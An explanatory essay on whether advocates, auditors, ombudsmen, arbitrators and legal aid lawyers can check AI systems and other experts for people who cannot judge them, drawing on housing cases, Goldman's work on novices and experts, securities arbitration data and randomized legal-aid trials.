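# Whether advocates, auditors and ombudsmen can oversee AI systems for people who cannot judge them

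## The problem of relying on someone else to check an AI system

Most people who use an AI system, or are affected by decisions it helped make, cannot tell whether its output is right. They may be able to rely on an intermediary, meaning a person, organization or system that checks or contests the AI system's conduct on their behalf. Lawyers, auditors and ombudsmen did this kind of work for clients, investors and citizens long before AI, and researchers are now testing AI systems in the same role. Whether this works depends partly on the old problem of trusting experts and partly on the newer problem of how much of an AI system an outsider can see.

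Housing advice shows the difficulty. In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, the law student Rania Bouzekrai (2026) describes a tenant who came to a university housing clinic with a dispute going back to 2022 and nine legal grounds for a claim, including late protection of her deposit, missing safety certificates, the removal of furniture, and noise. A chatbot had plainly helped. The list was confidently written and well organised, and the grievances were real. The clinic found that some of the advice was incomplete, some was wrong in small but important ways, and some had led her to expect things the law was unlikely to give her. Only the deposit claim survived the clinic's review.

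Nothing in the chatbot's text distinguished that claim from the other eight. To tell them apart, the tenant would have needed to know how courts treat such claims, and with that knowledge she probably wouldn't have needed the chatbot.

Samuel Robinson, a tenant in Tennessee, used AI to appeal against his eviction without a lawyer, and its errors were caught too late to help him. InternetUA's *Чоловік використав ШІ для оскарження виселення, але той вигадав судові цитати* (2026), citing WKRN, reports that the appeal court found invented quotations in his filing, many of them attributed to real cases, and upheld the eviction. Zachary Oswald, a legal aid lawyer, said that Robinson had no legal defence once he fell behind with the rent, and that a chatbot's assurances can keep a losing tenant from planning for the move.

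Some tenants win their cases with AI's help, so tenants cannot simply dismiss its legal advice as bad. Tangermann reports in *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* that a Californian who had lost a jury trial stopped working with a local tenant advocacy network, turned to ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity, and got her eviction overturned. In the case covered by Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*, two tenants who could not afford lawyers used AI legal software to win an appeal against their housing association. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* that a London renter used AI to draft his challenge to a small rent rise, and the tribunal cut his rent by about $279 a month. Reporters seek out striking wins and disasters, so these cases don't show how often the advice is good.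 Neither the Californian, who did better by leaving her human advocates for AI, nor the clinic's client, who did better by taking the AI's work to humans, could have known in advance which choice would work better.

Experiments with 288 lay people in Britain suggest that the wording of legal advice does little to help them judge it. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed 100 people answers to legal questions about traffic, planning and property, some written by a lawyer and some by a language model, and asked how willing they would be to act on each. Half the participants knew who had written each answer. Those who did not know were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's, and a second experiment with 78 people gave the same result. In a third, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did better than chance. The experiments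 did not measure the accuracy of the advice, so participants may not have been wrong to prefer the model's. One question was about a neighbour who seemed about to knock a house down without permission. The lawyer's answer relied on section 57 of the planning act, and the model's relied on section 196 and its rules for conservation areas. A reader who does not already know planning law can choose between them only by how they sound.

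Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and presumably give a smaller share of wrong answers. That helps the average user, but it does not help her pick out the wrong answers that remain.

### Credence goods and agents

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. For example, a driver whose mechanic replaced a gearbox knows that the car now runs, but not whether the old gearbox needed replacing. Legal advice is often a credence good too. A tenant who loses may have had bad advice, or good advice and a weak case, and a tenant who drops a claim on advice never learns what a court would have decided. Competition normally moves customers away from bad sellers, but it works poorly when customers cannot tell which sellers are bad.

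A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and has somewhat different interests. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does. She can try to pay for results instead of effort, but she cannot measure the results when she is buying a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The problem can arise with a chatbot even if the chatbot wants nothing, because the company that trains and sells it has interests. An answer that pleases the customer is good for business whether or not it later holds up in court.

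### How a novice can choose between experts

Suppose the tenant gets a second opinion and it contradicts the first. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice like her can ever have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. Plato raised a similar worry when his Socrates wondered whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, and listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

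Hearing experts argue helps a novice less than one would hope. Much of an expert's case rests on premises that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot establish whether they are true given what she knows. She is also badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, she does have some evidence about who knows more. But Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since a skilled debater or a coached witness has both. Language models write highly polished prose, so polish has lost much of whatever value it had as a sign of knowledge.

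Counting heads has a subtler flaw. Let H be some claim, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The strength of this evidence is the ratio between the probability that both would believe H if it were true and the probability that both would believe it if it were false. That ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

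The first factor measures how strong X's opinion is as evidence on its own, and the second measures how much Y's opinion adds. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. Y adds weight only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake. The same arithmetic applies when a tenant puts her question to a second chatbot. If the two chatbots learned from much the same text and tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

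Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that a follower's careful choice of whom to follow is some evidence about the leader, even if every later opinion is a copy. The number of people who agree can therefore carry a little weight, but the second chatbot's agreement doesn't gain weight this way because its errors did not come from a careful choice.

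Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient who could not follow the studies could still ask who had paid for them. Bias shared by a whole profession is much harder for an outsider to see.

Track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today can become one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone outside that day can see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right in this way must know something. But the novice usually needs her answer before the record exists, or has no way to look it up. Goldman's example is a juror, who can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. The clinic's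 client may see only one dispute end, which isn't enough to establish a track record.

Intermediaries raise the same problems. If the tenant asks somebody to check the chatbot, she no longer has to judge whether it has the law right, but she does have to judge the checker, who is also an expert selling a credence good and an agent with its own interests. If she hires someone to check the checker, she has to judge that person too.

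Relying on a checker can still help when the checker is easier to judge than the thing it checks. A tenant can find out whether a law clinic takes money from landlords much more easily than whether a limitation period has expired. A clinic that handles hundreds of disputes also builds up a record that no single client could assemble. Goldman ended by asking what sorts of intermediary might bring novices closer to "justified credence than blind trust", but did not answer the question.

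### Advocates, auditors and ombudsmen

An advocate takes the side of one person or group in a dispute. The advocate receives the client's account, her papers and whatever the other side must disclose, then presents the arguments worth making. Advocates can't order anyone to do anything, so their influence depends entirely on the court, tribunal or official who hears them and on the other side's wish to avoid a ruling. Much of advocacy is telling the client no, so the housing clinic was doing an advocate's work when it threw out eight claims.

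An auditor examines a system or a firm against a standard, using access to records, staff or a working copy of the software, and reports the findings. Auditors don't act for any single complainant and usually can't order changes, so they depend on a regulator, a buyer or the press to act on a bad report. The firm under examination often grants the access and pays the fee. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) sets out a plan by Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, for auditors who have no contract with the firm. Raji said that journalists, academics, law firms and civil society groups had exposed many faulty systems from outside, but that they had no legal protection and some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop them. Raji wanted a national system for reporting incidents, a board to certify auditors and set standards, and a duty on companies to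 give certified auditors data through a regulator. Many of these outside auditors speak for an affected group, so the roles of auditor and advocate overlap.

An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints from the public. It gathers an account and documents from the body complained about, decides whether that body acted properly, and recommends a remedy. Complaining to an ombudsman is normally cheaper than suing, but the body can usually decline the recommendation, and then the ombudsman can do little except publicize the case.

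Advocates, auditors and ombudsmen do different parts of what an injured person would otherwise have to do alone. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide seeking redress for harm by an AI system into four steps: starting the process, finding the right avenue, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to the decision. Even starting the process is hard, because people often do not know that an AI system was involved. The four steps together take time, money, and technical and legal skill, which people at the margins of society are the least likely to have. Pi and Proctor also warn against stopping at reports of harm, because a report alone gives the injured person nothing.

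### Five questions for any intermediary

The cases that follow range from arbitration to AI systems that watch other AI systems. The same five questions apply to all of them.

- Access: what can the intermediary see?
- Competence: can it judge what it sees?
- Independence: who picks it, who pays it, and who can dismiss it?
- Power: what follows when it objects?
- Reach: how many of the people who need it does it serve?

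In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. They note that overseers can intervene only if they understand the system well enough to see the need and have enough control to act. The worst case, they argue, is an overseer who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so, because everyone else then believes that somebody is in charge.

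Britain had something close to this in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Union's data protection supervisor, uses the episode as a warning. It reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, and that Ofqual's own External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Lack of access and power was a bigger problem than lack of competence.

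Legislators have begun to fill some of the gaps. Pi and Proctor note two late additions to the EU's AI Act. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, which might lead to power if the authority acts. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which is a kind of access.

People discussing oversight can easily forget to ask how many people a checker reaches. Even an excellent checker does little for most people if they never meet it. Bouzekrai cites Law Society data that 44% of the UK lacks access to a local housing advice provider, and the client with nine claims saw the clinic only because it could offer her a last-minute slot.

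AI could in principle widen that reach. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Some use AI to do part of the checking, for instance by having two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge.

### What an approval is worth

A small model shows how the questions interact. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no study.

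A fraction b of an AI system's outputs are wrong. An independent checker objects to a wrong output with probability s and mistakenly objects to a right one with probability f. With probability c, the checker has been captured, meaning that it has drifted towards serving those it oversees, and it approves everything. If the user sees an approval, how likely is it that the output is wrong?

A wrong output gets approved in two ways. Either the checker is captured, with probability c, or it is independent and misses the error, with probability (1 − c)(1 − s). So wrong, approved outputs make up this share of the total:

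b[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)]

By the same reasoning, right and approved outputs make up (1 − b)[c + (1 − c)(1 − f)]. The chance that an approved output is wrong is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

b[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)] / { b[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)] + (1 − b)[c + (1 − c)(1 − f)] }

Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong (b = 0.2), and a checker who has not been captured rejects 80% of the wrong ones (s = 0.8) and 10% of the right ones (f = 0.1). With no risk of capture, the checker approves 40 of the 200 wrong outputs in every 1,000 and 720 of the 800 right ones, so about 5% of approved outputs are wrong. If the risk of capture is 30% (c = 0.3), the figure is about 11%. If capture is certain (c = 1), it is 20%, the same as with no checker. Like Goldman's disciple, a captured checker agrees whether or not the output is right, so its approval is no evidence that the output is right. It may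 even do harm, if the user takes more risks because she thinks the figure is 5%.

The user cannot observe c, and she cannot reliably infer it by counting objections, even though a captured checker never objects. The checker objects to 24% of outputs when c is 0 and to 16.8% when c is 0.3. But an independent checker would also object to 16.8% if only about 9.7% of the AI system's outputs were wrong. About 2% of approvals would then be wrong, compared with 11% when c is 0.3, with the same rate of objections. To tell these cases apart, she would need to know how often the AI system errs, which is what she wanted the checker for. A real captured checker would also object now and then to small things to hide its capture. This is why the question of independence is about appointment, pay and dismissal, which outsiders can sometimes find out about, rather than honesty, which they mostly can't judge.

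Unlike an approval, an objection is equally reliable at any value of c below 1, because only an independent checker ever objects. Two in three objections are to outputs that are wrong. But an objection changes the output only if somebody acts on it, so let p be the chance that it leads to a correction. The share of all outputs that are wrong and stay wrong is then b[1 − p(1 − c)s]. A fully independent checker whose objections always lead to corrections cuts this share from 20% to 4%. If only half of its objections do, the share is 12%, which is worse than the 8.8% left by a checker with a 30% chance of capture whose objections always lead to corrections. When p is zero, as it was for Ofqual's advisory group, the share stays at 20% however accurate and honest the checker is.

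## How frequent litigants gain from helping to choose the arbitrator

An arbitrator is a private judge whose ruling binds both sides, usually without appeal. Many American companies require arbitration in their standard contracts, so a customer with a complaint can't take it to an ordinary court. Both sides normally help choose the arbitrator, but the company has usually been through arbitration many more times than the customer.

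### Repeat players and one-shotters

Legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) is the classic account of how that experience helps. Galanter distinguished repeat players, who take part in many similar disputes over time, from one-shotters, who do so once or rarely. An insurance company is a repeat player, and a person hurt in a car crash is a one-shotter. Most repeat players are richer than their opponents, but some are poor. A destitute alcoholic may be in court constantly and gain nothing from it, because he has no resources to plan with.

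A repeat player has an advantage before any dispute begins, because it writes the contract and keeps the records. It also already has specialists and can spread their cost over many cases. Over time, it gets to know the officials. Galanter quotes a study by Jacob of a small claims court where the clerk scheduled hearings to suit the creditors who sued most often, came to know them, and tended to be more receptive to their side than to the debtors'. Reputation helps too, because a company that expects more disputes has a reason to carry out its threats. A one-shotter has no future dealings to protect, so she can partly offset this advantage if she convinces the company that she will fight hard.

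Repeat players can also spread their risk over many cases. Suppose an injured driver has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 in court (the numbers are invented). Her claim is worth $60,000 on average, but she has only one case, so she may well accept $45,000 to avoid a 40% chance of getting nothing. An insurer facing a thousand such claims can afford to lose any one of them. If every claimant settles for $45,000, the insurer pays $15 million less on average than if it fought every claim, before counting legal costs.

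Finally, a repeat player has a stake in the rules that will govern its next case. It can lobby for better rules, settle cases that it expects would set a bad precedent, and take to judgment those that it expects would set a good one. Settlements generally set no precedent, so case law may come to favour repeat players even if every judge is impartial. Galanter takes an example from Macaulay's study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases. The dealers were more interested in the money. Critics later accused the Australian government of similarly avoiding precedents during Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

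Galanter called all this speculative, and it is hard to test as a whole. Epp points out in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* that Galanter's article predicts parties with more resources will do better because they are more likely to be repeat players. A study that finds rich parties winning therefore doesn't show whether they won because of their money or because they were repeat players.

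### Organising the one-shotters

Galanter proposed organising one-shotters into a body that can act as a repeat player, such as a tenants' union or a civil rights group. Such a body can gather information, hire experts, and turn down a tempting settlement to seek a better legal rule. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint, offers some of these advantages without requiring an organisation. It also stops the company from accepting losses in some cases to do better across many, since a single loss might now ruin it.

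Public officials can press claims on people's behalf, but Galanter thought this was usually a weak form of organisation. Officials have more law to enforce than they can manage, and they tend to avoid suing respectable institutions. Large, scattered groups are also hard to organise, and a body that speaks for one-shotters can become a repeat player in disputes with its own members, as some workers at odds with their unions have found.

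Landlords in Philadelphia already have something like Galanter's remedy through their lawyers. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction*, studied 755,004 landlord-tenant court records from 1969 to 2022. In a typical year, the ten busiest lawyers for landlords, about 3–4% of those active, handled 82% of the cases in which the landlord had a lawyer. A landlord who rarely goes to court can therefore hire a lawyer who is there regularly.

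The effect on tenants is less clear. Landlords filed more cases after taking on specialist lawyers, but Papamichalis and Ruane think a broader reorganisation around the same time may explain the rise. Among cases brought by the same landlord, those with specialist lawyers had fewer agreed judgments, a lower share of fees in the sums awarded, and much less wording that would trigger a lockout. Some of these differences may be good for tenants. The study is strong evidence that repeat players dominate eviction filings, but much weaker evidence that tenants lose more as a result. It also doesn't establish how far having their own lawyer would offset the landlord's advantage for tenants.

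### Striking names from a random list

Arbitration gives repeat players another way to gain an advantage, because they help choose the arbitrator. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied 4,699 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Almost all brokerage contracts require arbitration, which is administered by the industry's regulator, FINRA. The median investor asked for $240,000.

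For most of the period, FINRA's software drew ten names at random from the area's roster of arbitrators. Since 2007 each side has been able to strike up to four of the ten. Both sides then rank the remaining names, and the candidate with the best combined rank gets the case. Larger claims go to a panel of three, with a separate list for each seat. Arbitrators earn about $300 per hearing, and only if the parties pick them.

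Striking is meant to remove extreme arbitrators. Suppose there are ten on the list, and number 1 always awards 10% of what the investor asks for, number 2 awards 20%, and so on up to 100%. If both sides know this, the firm strikes numbers 7 to 10 and the investor strikes numbers 1 to 4. That leaves 5 and 6, and if chance decides between them, the expected award is 55%, the same as the average for the whole list. If only the firm knows, the investor strikes at random. The case is then equally likely to go to any of numbers 1 to 6, and the expected award falls to 35%.

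To see whether real firms have this advantage, Egan and colleagues had to measure which way each arbitrator leans. They took each award as a share of the amount requested, and split it up statistically:

award share = effect of the case + effect of the place + effect of the time + effect of the arbitrator + error

The case characteristics included the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. The arbitrator's effect is how much more or less she tends to award than other arbitrators do in similar cases in the same place and time. Because this measure is relative, it can't show whether awards in general are too low.

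It is also noisy, since many arbitrators decided only a few cases. Adding the arbitrators' identities raised the share of variation explained from 19% to 55%. But when Egan and colleagues shuffled the arbitrators among the cases at random, the share still rose to 37%, so chance could account for about half of the increase. They therefore scaled the estimates down. Even then, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

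The data for 536 of the cases also include the lists of names that the two sides received. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. The names were drawn at random, so both groups had the same chance of being listed, and the gap must have arisen afterwards.

Investors receive a report on each candidate that lists her earlier cases, and could in principle use it to work out which side she tends to favor. Egan and colleagues think few do, because people fail to shop around even for much simpler things. Brokerage firms reportedly keep their own lists of arbitrators to strike.

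### Why the whole pool shifts

An arbitrator who sincerely favors small awards gets more work than one who sincerely favors large ones, though neither has done anything wrong. If arbitrators notice this, they have a reason to change how they decide.

In the model that Egan and colleagues built, each arbitrator has a belief b about the fair award, but can choose to award a different amount, a. Her expected payoff is

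Γ(a) × (fee − θ|a − b|)

Here Γ(a) is her chance of selection, and θ measures how much she dislikes departing from what she thinks fair. If only firms can tell arbitrators apart, a lower award raises her chance of selection, so she may set a below b. Setting the derivative of her payoff to zero gives the size of the gap:

b − a = fee/θ − Γ(a)/|Γ′(a)|

If the right-hand side is negative, she awards what she thinks fair. Otherwise, a higher fee widens the gap between her award and that amount, and a stronger sense of fairness narrows it. The gap is also wider when a small cut in her awards raises her chance of selection by more.

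In the list of ten, arbitrator 7 can avoid the firm's strike by awarding slightly less than arbitrator 6. Arbitrator 6 then risks being struck and has a reason to award less too. Arbitrators who cared only about their fees would continue until all of them awarded as little as possible. An outsider comparing them would then find no bias, because they would all decide alike.

Arbitrators' sense of fairness stops the race before that point. Egan and colleagues estimated how strong it is from the 2007 rule change, which replaced unlimited strikes with four per list. Awards rose by roughly 5 percentage points afterwards. In the model, this implies that an arbitrator would award 1 percentage point less than she thinks fair for an extra $100 of income.

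The average award in the data was 53% of the request. Egan and colleagues estimate that it would have been 61% if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator, a difference of about $60,000 per case. About 60% of this difference comes from firms being better at striking arbitrators from the lists, and the other 40% from arbitrators shifting their awards to get chosen. The lists directly support the figure for striking, but the figure for shifting depends much more on the model, since nobody can observe what an arbitrator privately thinks is fair.

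If the model is right, expert help can't fully protect a single investor. She may strike as well as the firm does, but she still faces arbitrators who have adapted to uninformed investors. If all investors were informed, arbitrators would have no incentive to adapt in this way. AI agents might help more investors become informed, because they could read thousands of past awards and draft a strike list cheaply. An agent would help a single investor only to strike better. The pool of arbitrators would change only if enough investors used agents to affect who gets appointed.

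Egan and colleagues suggest limiting both sides' influence over the choice, and loosening the link between an arbitrator's income and her selection, perhaps with a flat wage. They also used the model to estimate the effects of specific changes:

| Change to the system | Effect on the average award (percentage points of the request) |
|---|---|
| Neither side has a say in the choice | about +8 |
| Six strikes each instead of four | −6 |
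| A list of 15 names instead of 10, with four strikes | +3.7 |
| A list of 15 names with six strikes | −0.7 |
| Double the arbitrators' fee | −6 |
| Cut the fee by 25% | about +1 |

More strikes and higher fees, which reformers have proposed as ways to get better arbitrators, help firms when only firms are informed. More strikes let firms remove more of the arbitrators they dislike, and higher fees give arbitrators more reason to please firms. If both sides were informed, these changes would bring awards closer to the middle. FINRA adopted the combination of 15 names and six strikes for one of its lists in 2017. Taking the choice away from both sides would make awards depend more on which arbitrators happened to be drawn, and a cautious investor might prefer a lower but more predictable award.

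### Skill, case selection and bias

Earlier research found that arbitrators were much more alike. Ashenfelter and colleagues argued in 1992 that selection makes them "statistically exchangeable", because anyone known to favour one side loses work. Egan and colleagues reply that this research mostly covered experiments or disputes between unions and employers, in which both sides were equally informed. Both findings may well be right, because letting the parties choose can do little harm when both know which arbitrators to reject, but a lot of harm when only one does.

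A company may also win often because it settles the cases it expects to lose. It would then have an excellent record even before an impartial arbitrator, so a high win rate is poor evidence of bias. Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton accept that studies of consumer and employment arbitration awards have found a repeat-player effect, and they investigate where it comes from.

The arbitrator lists avoid much of this problem because they let us compare candidates for the same case, so the strength of the case is the same for all of them. The measure of leaning could still be off if some arbitrators had tended to get weaker cases. Egan and colleagues checked this by adding far more detail about each case, and by using the distance arbitrators had to travel, which affects who serves but probably has little to do with their leanings. The estimates barely changed. Firms' advantage also fell by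 more than half after the 2007 limit on strikes, as one would expect if striking caused it.

Skill in choosing arbitrators does matter, and investors can buy some of it. Those who hired lawyers specialising in arbitration got arbitrators whose awards ran about 8 percentage points higher than those of arbitrators in cases where investors had no lawyer. People who find such a lawyer may be more sophisticated to begin with, so the lawyers may not account for the whole difference. There is only modest evidence that more experienced firms get friendlier arbitrators than less experienced firms. The advantage seems to come from knowledge of the arbitrators, which parties usually acquire through repeated arbitration.

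### Arbitration in AI companies' terms

A large AI company is well placed to be a repeat player. It writes the contract, and it can see complaints from all its users and learn which errors recur, what they cost to settle and which arguments work. A user sees only one dispute and often can't tell whether the output was wrong.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, require binding arbitration and prohibit class actions. Different terms apply in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, and can still take individual claims to a small claims court. Before arbitration, the two sides must spend up to 60 days trying to settle. The user starts this step by stating the product and category of dispute on a form, OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*. The answers could give the company a sorted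 record of complaints, and the waiting period gives it a chance to settle the strongest ones before any arbitrator sees them. Galanter's theory would predict that OpenAI uses the process this way, though it may not.

If the talks fail, either side can go to a private firm, National Arbitration and Mediation, for a hearing before a single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California. The terms don't specify how the parties choose the arbitrator, so it is unclear whether the findings on securities arbitration apply.

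The arbitrator's leaning may matter less than the sums at stake. OpenAI limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Few people will go through arbitration for $100. The investors in the securities study typically had $240,000 in dispute, which is enough to pay for a lawyer and a hearing.

OpenAI's terms leave claimants some room to organise. If the same or similar lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration firm groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. Claimants who share a lawyer gain some of a repeat player's knowledge, and batching makes their claims cheaper both to bring and to defend against.

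Some other AI companies do not require arbitration. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025, send disputes to the state or federal courts in San Francisco and contain no arbitration clause or class action waiver. Neither side chooses the judge, and a user can try to bring a class action. The cap on liability is about as low, at $100 or six months' payments, so a class action may be the only practical way to bring many of these claims.

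A court may refuse to enforce an arbitration clause. Devin Rose paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, a chatbot subscription from xAI, and alleges that the company then charged him for three more months without clear notice that the subscription would renew. He lost about $90, but he wants to sue on behalf of other subscribers too. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that on 22 October a federal judge let the case stay in court because xAI's sign-up page had not made its terms conspicuous enough. A company can fix that by redesigning the page. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft also failed to force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration, but that the judge threw out their antitrust claim.

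Eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states filed separately but share counsel, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so they can spread the cost of preparation much as a repeat player does. They are also not users who clicked to accept OpenAI's terms. But the attorneys general decide which grievances to take up, and a user whose complaint is not among them still has to start with OpenAI's form.

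## What a lawyer changes in eviction and benefit cases

A person whose complaint no attorney general takes up may still find her own lawyer, but how much the lawyer would help is hard to show. American legal aid offices turn away many people who ask for help, and a few have let researchers choose by lottery who gets an offer. In one Massachusetts trial, the offer of a full-service lawyer roughly doubled a tenant's chance of keeping her home, but in another the researchers found no difference.

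### Why success rates mislead

Comparing people who had lawyers with people who did not can mislead, because the two groups usually differ before any lawyer does anything. Researchers call this a selection effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 tenants face eviction and half of them have strong cases. Strong cases succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 10%, with or without a lawyer. Lawyers take 200 clients, 160 with strong cases and 40 with weak ones. Their clients win 100 cases, or 50%, while the other 800 tenants win 250, or 31%. The difference of 19 percentage points comes entirely from which cases the lawyers took.

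The bias can also make lawyers look less effective than they are. An office that saves its lawyers for the most desperate tenants may have a poor record and still do a lot of good.

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of studies of lawyers in civil cases and considered only two credible, both of them randomised. They added that an untrustworthy result isn't necessarily wrong.

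Legal aid providers still publish success rates, but these alone don't show how many clients would have avoided a judgment anyway. In Nashville, the Legal Aid Society reports a March 2026 evaluation of the city's eviction programme, in which lawyers who gave extended help achieved the most common goal, preventing a judgment or a forced move, in 92% of cases. In the Memphis trial described below, 39% of tenants who were not offered a lawyer had no judgment against them six months later. A service that contests automated decisions could mislead people in the same way by advertising how many it overturns, since it may mostly take on decisions that any review would have overturned.

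### The offer of a lawyer and the use of one

A lottery removes the selection effect only if researchers compare everyone who won with everyone who lost. Some winners never answer the lawyer's calls, and some losers find a lawyer elsewhere. These people are not a random group, so leaving them out can bring back the selection effect. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) cites a Californian trial whose evaluators undid the random assignment by dropping 31 people who had an offer but no lawyer and 10 who had a lawyer but no offer.

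Comparing all winners with all losers gives the effect of an offer. To get from there to the effect of actually having a lawyer, researchers use a simple relationship:

effect of the offer = (increase in the share of people with a lawyer) × (average effect of a lawyer on those who take up the offer)

In Memphis, offering tenants one of the programme's lawyers raised the share who had one by 60.8 percentage points and cut the share with an eviction judgment by 13.9 points. Dividing 13.9 by 0.608 gives an estimated reduction of about 22.9 points from having a lawyer. Caspi and Rafkin report 22.5 because they let their software pick the statistical controls separately for each estimate. The calculation assumes that an offer has no effect on tenants who don't take it up, and the result applies only to the kind of tenant who would accept.

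A city deciding whether to fund a programme mostly needs to know the effect of offering people a lawyer, because it can't make anyone accept. A tenant about to sign with a lawyer cares about the effect of having one.

### Three trials in Massachusetts

Greiner and Pattanayak ran their own trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a well-regarded office run by law students under faculty supervision. Its clients were in disputes over unemployment benefits. After the state's first ruling on eligibility, either side could appeal to an administrative law judge, who heard the case afresh in a short, trial-like hearing. The bureau's offer of help had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, but it delayed the decision by about two weeks on average. Greiner and Pattanayak could not reach a firm conclusion about whether actually having a lawyer affected claimants' chances of winning,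 but it also delayed the decision.

They did not take this as a sign of bad lawyering. The bureau's outreach may have attracted capable, motivated people who would have managed by themselves. The judges may have been good at helping people without lawyers, or the issues may have been simple.

The delay probably did some harm. The state had wrongly refused about a third of the bureau's clients, who would eventually win, so a later decision presumably made them wait longer for their money. A tenant facing eviction usually gains from two more weeks, because she spends them at home. Whether delay helps depends on what happens to the person during the dispute. An advocate contesting an automated benefit cut should therefore first ask whether payments continue during the appeal. If they have already stopped, a thorough appeal that takes months may be worse for the client than a hasty one.

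The other two Massachusetts trials concerned evictions. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) covers the first, which involved 129 cases in a District Court. Most of the tenants and other occupants attended a session that explained the eviction process and helped them fill in forms. A lottery then determined that 76 of the 129 would be offered a lawyer for the whole case, while the other 53 got no more than the limited help. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest. In cases that were mainly about money, those offered a lawyer gained payments or waived rent worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months' for the rest.

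Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, report a parallel trial of 184 occupants, most of whose disputes went to a specialised Housing Court if they reached court at all. Eighty-five were offered a full-service lawyer. The other 99 could use a "lawyer for the day", who helped them negotiate in the hallway and in mediation but did not argue in court or file motions. Lawyers spent about 12.4 hours on each person in the first group and about 1.7 hours on each person in the second. The groups did not differ significantly in who kept their homes, what they paid, or any other important outcome.

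A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If about half the tenants kept their homes, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 21 percentage points between the groups, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. But the two groups had similar averages on most measures, so an effect as large as the one in the District Court is unlikely.

One possible reason the extra ten hours achieved so little is that the limited help was better than in the District Court, because it included a lawyer in the negotiations. Another is how clients came to the programme. In the District Court trial, the legal aid office had put a lot of resources into finding people for whom limited help would not be enough.

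Forceful mediation and the judge's encouragement to settle may also have limited what lawyers could change in the Housing Court, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The court sent nearly everyone to mediation before a housing specialist, and slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy describe the style of mediation as evaluative, predictive and forceful. Of the 137 cases that went to litigation, only seven had a hearing to take evidence, and the average case had 0.24 contested rulings.

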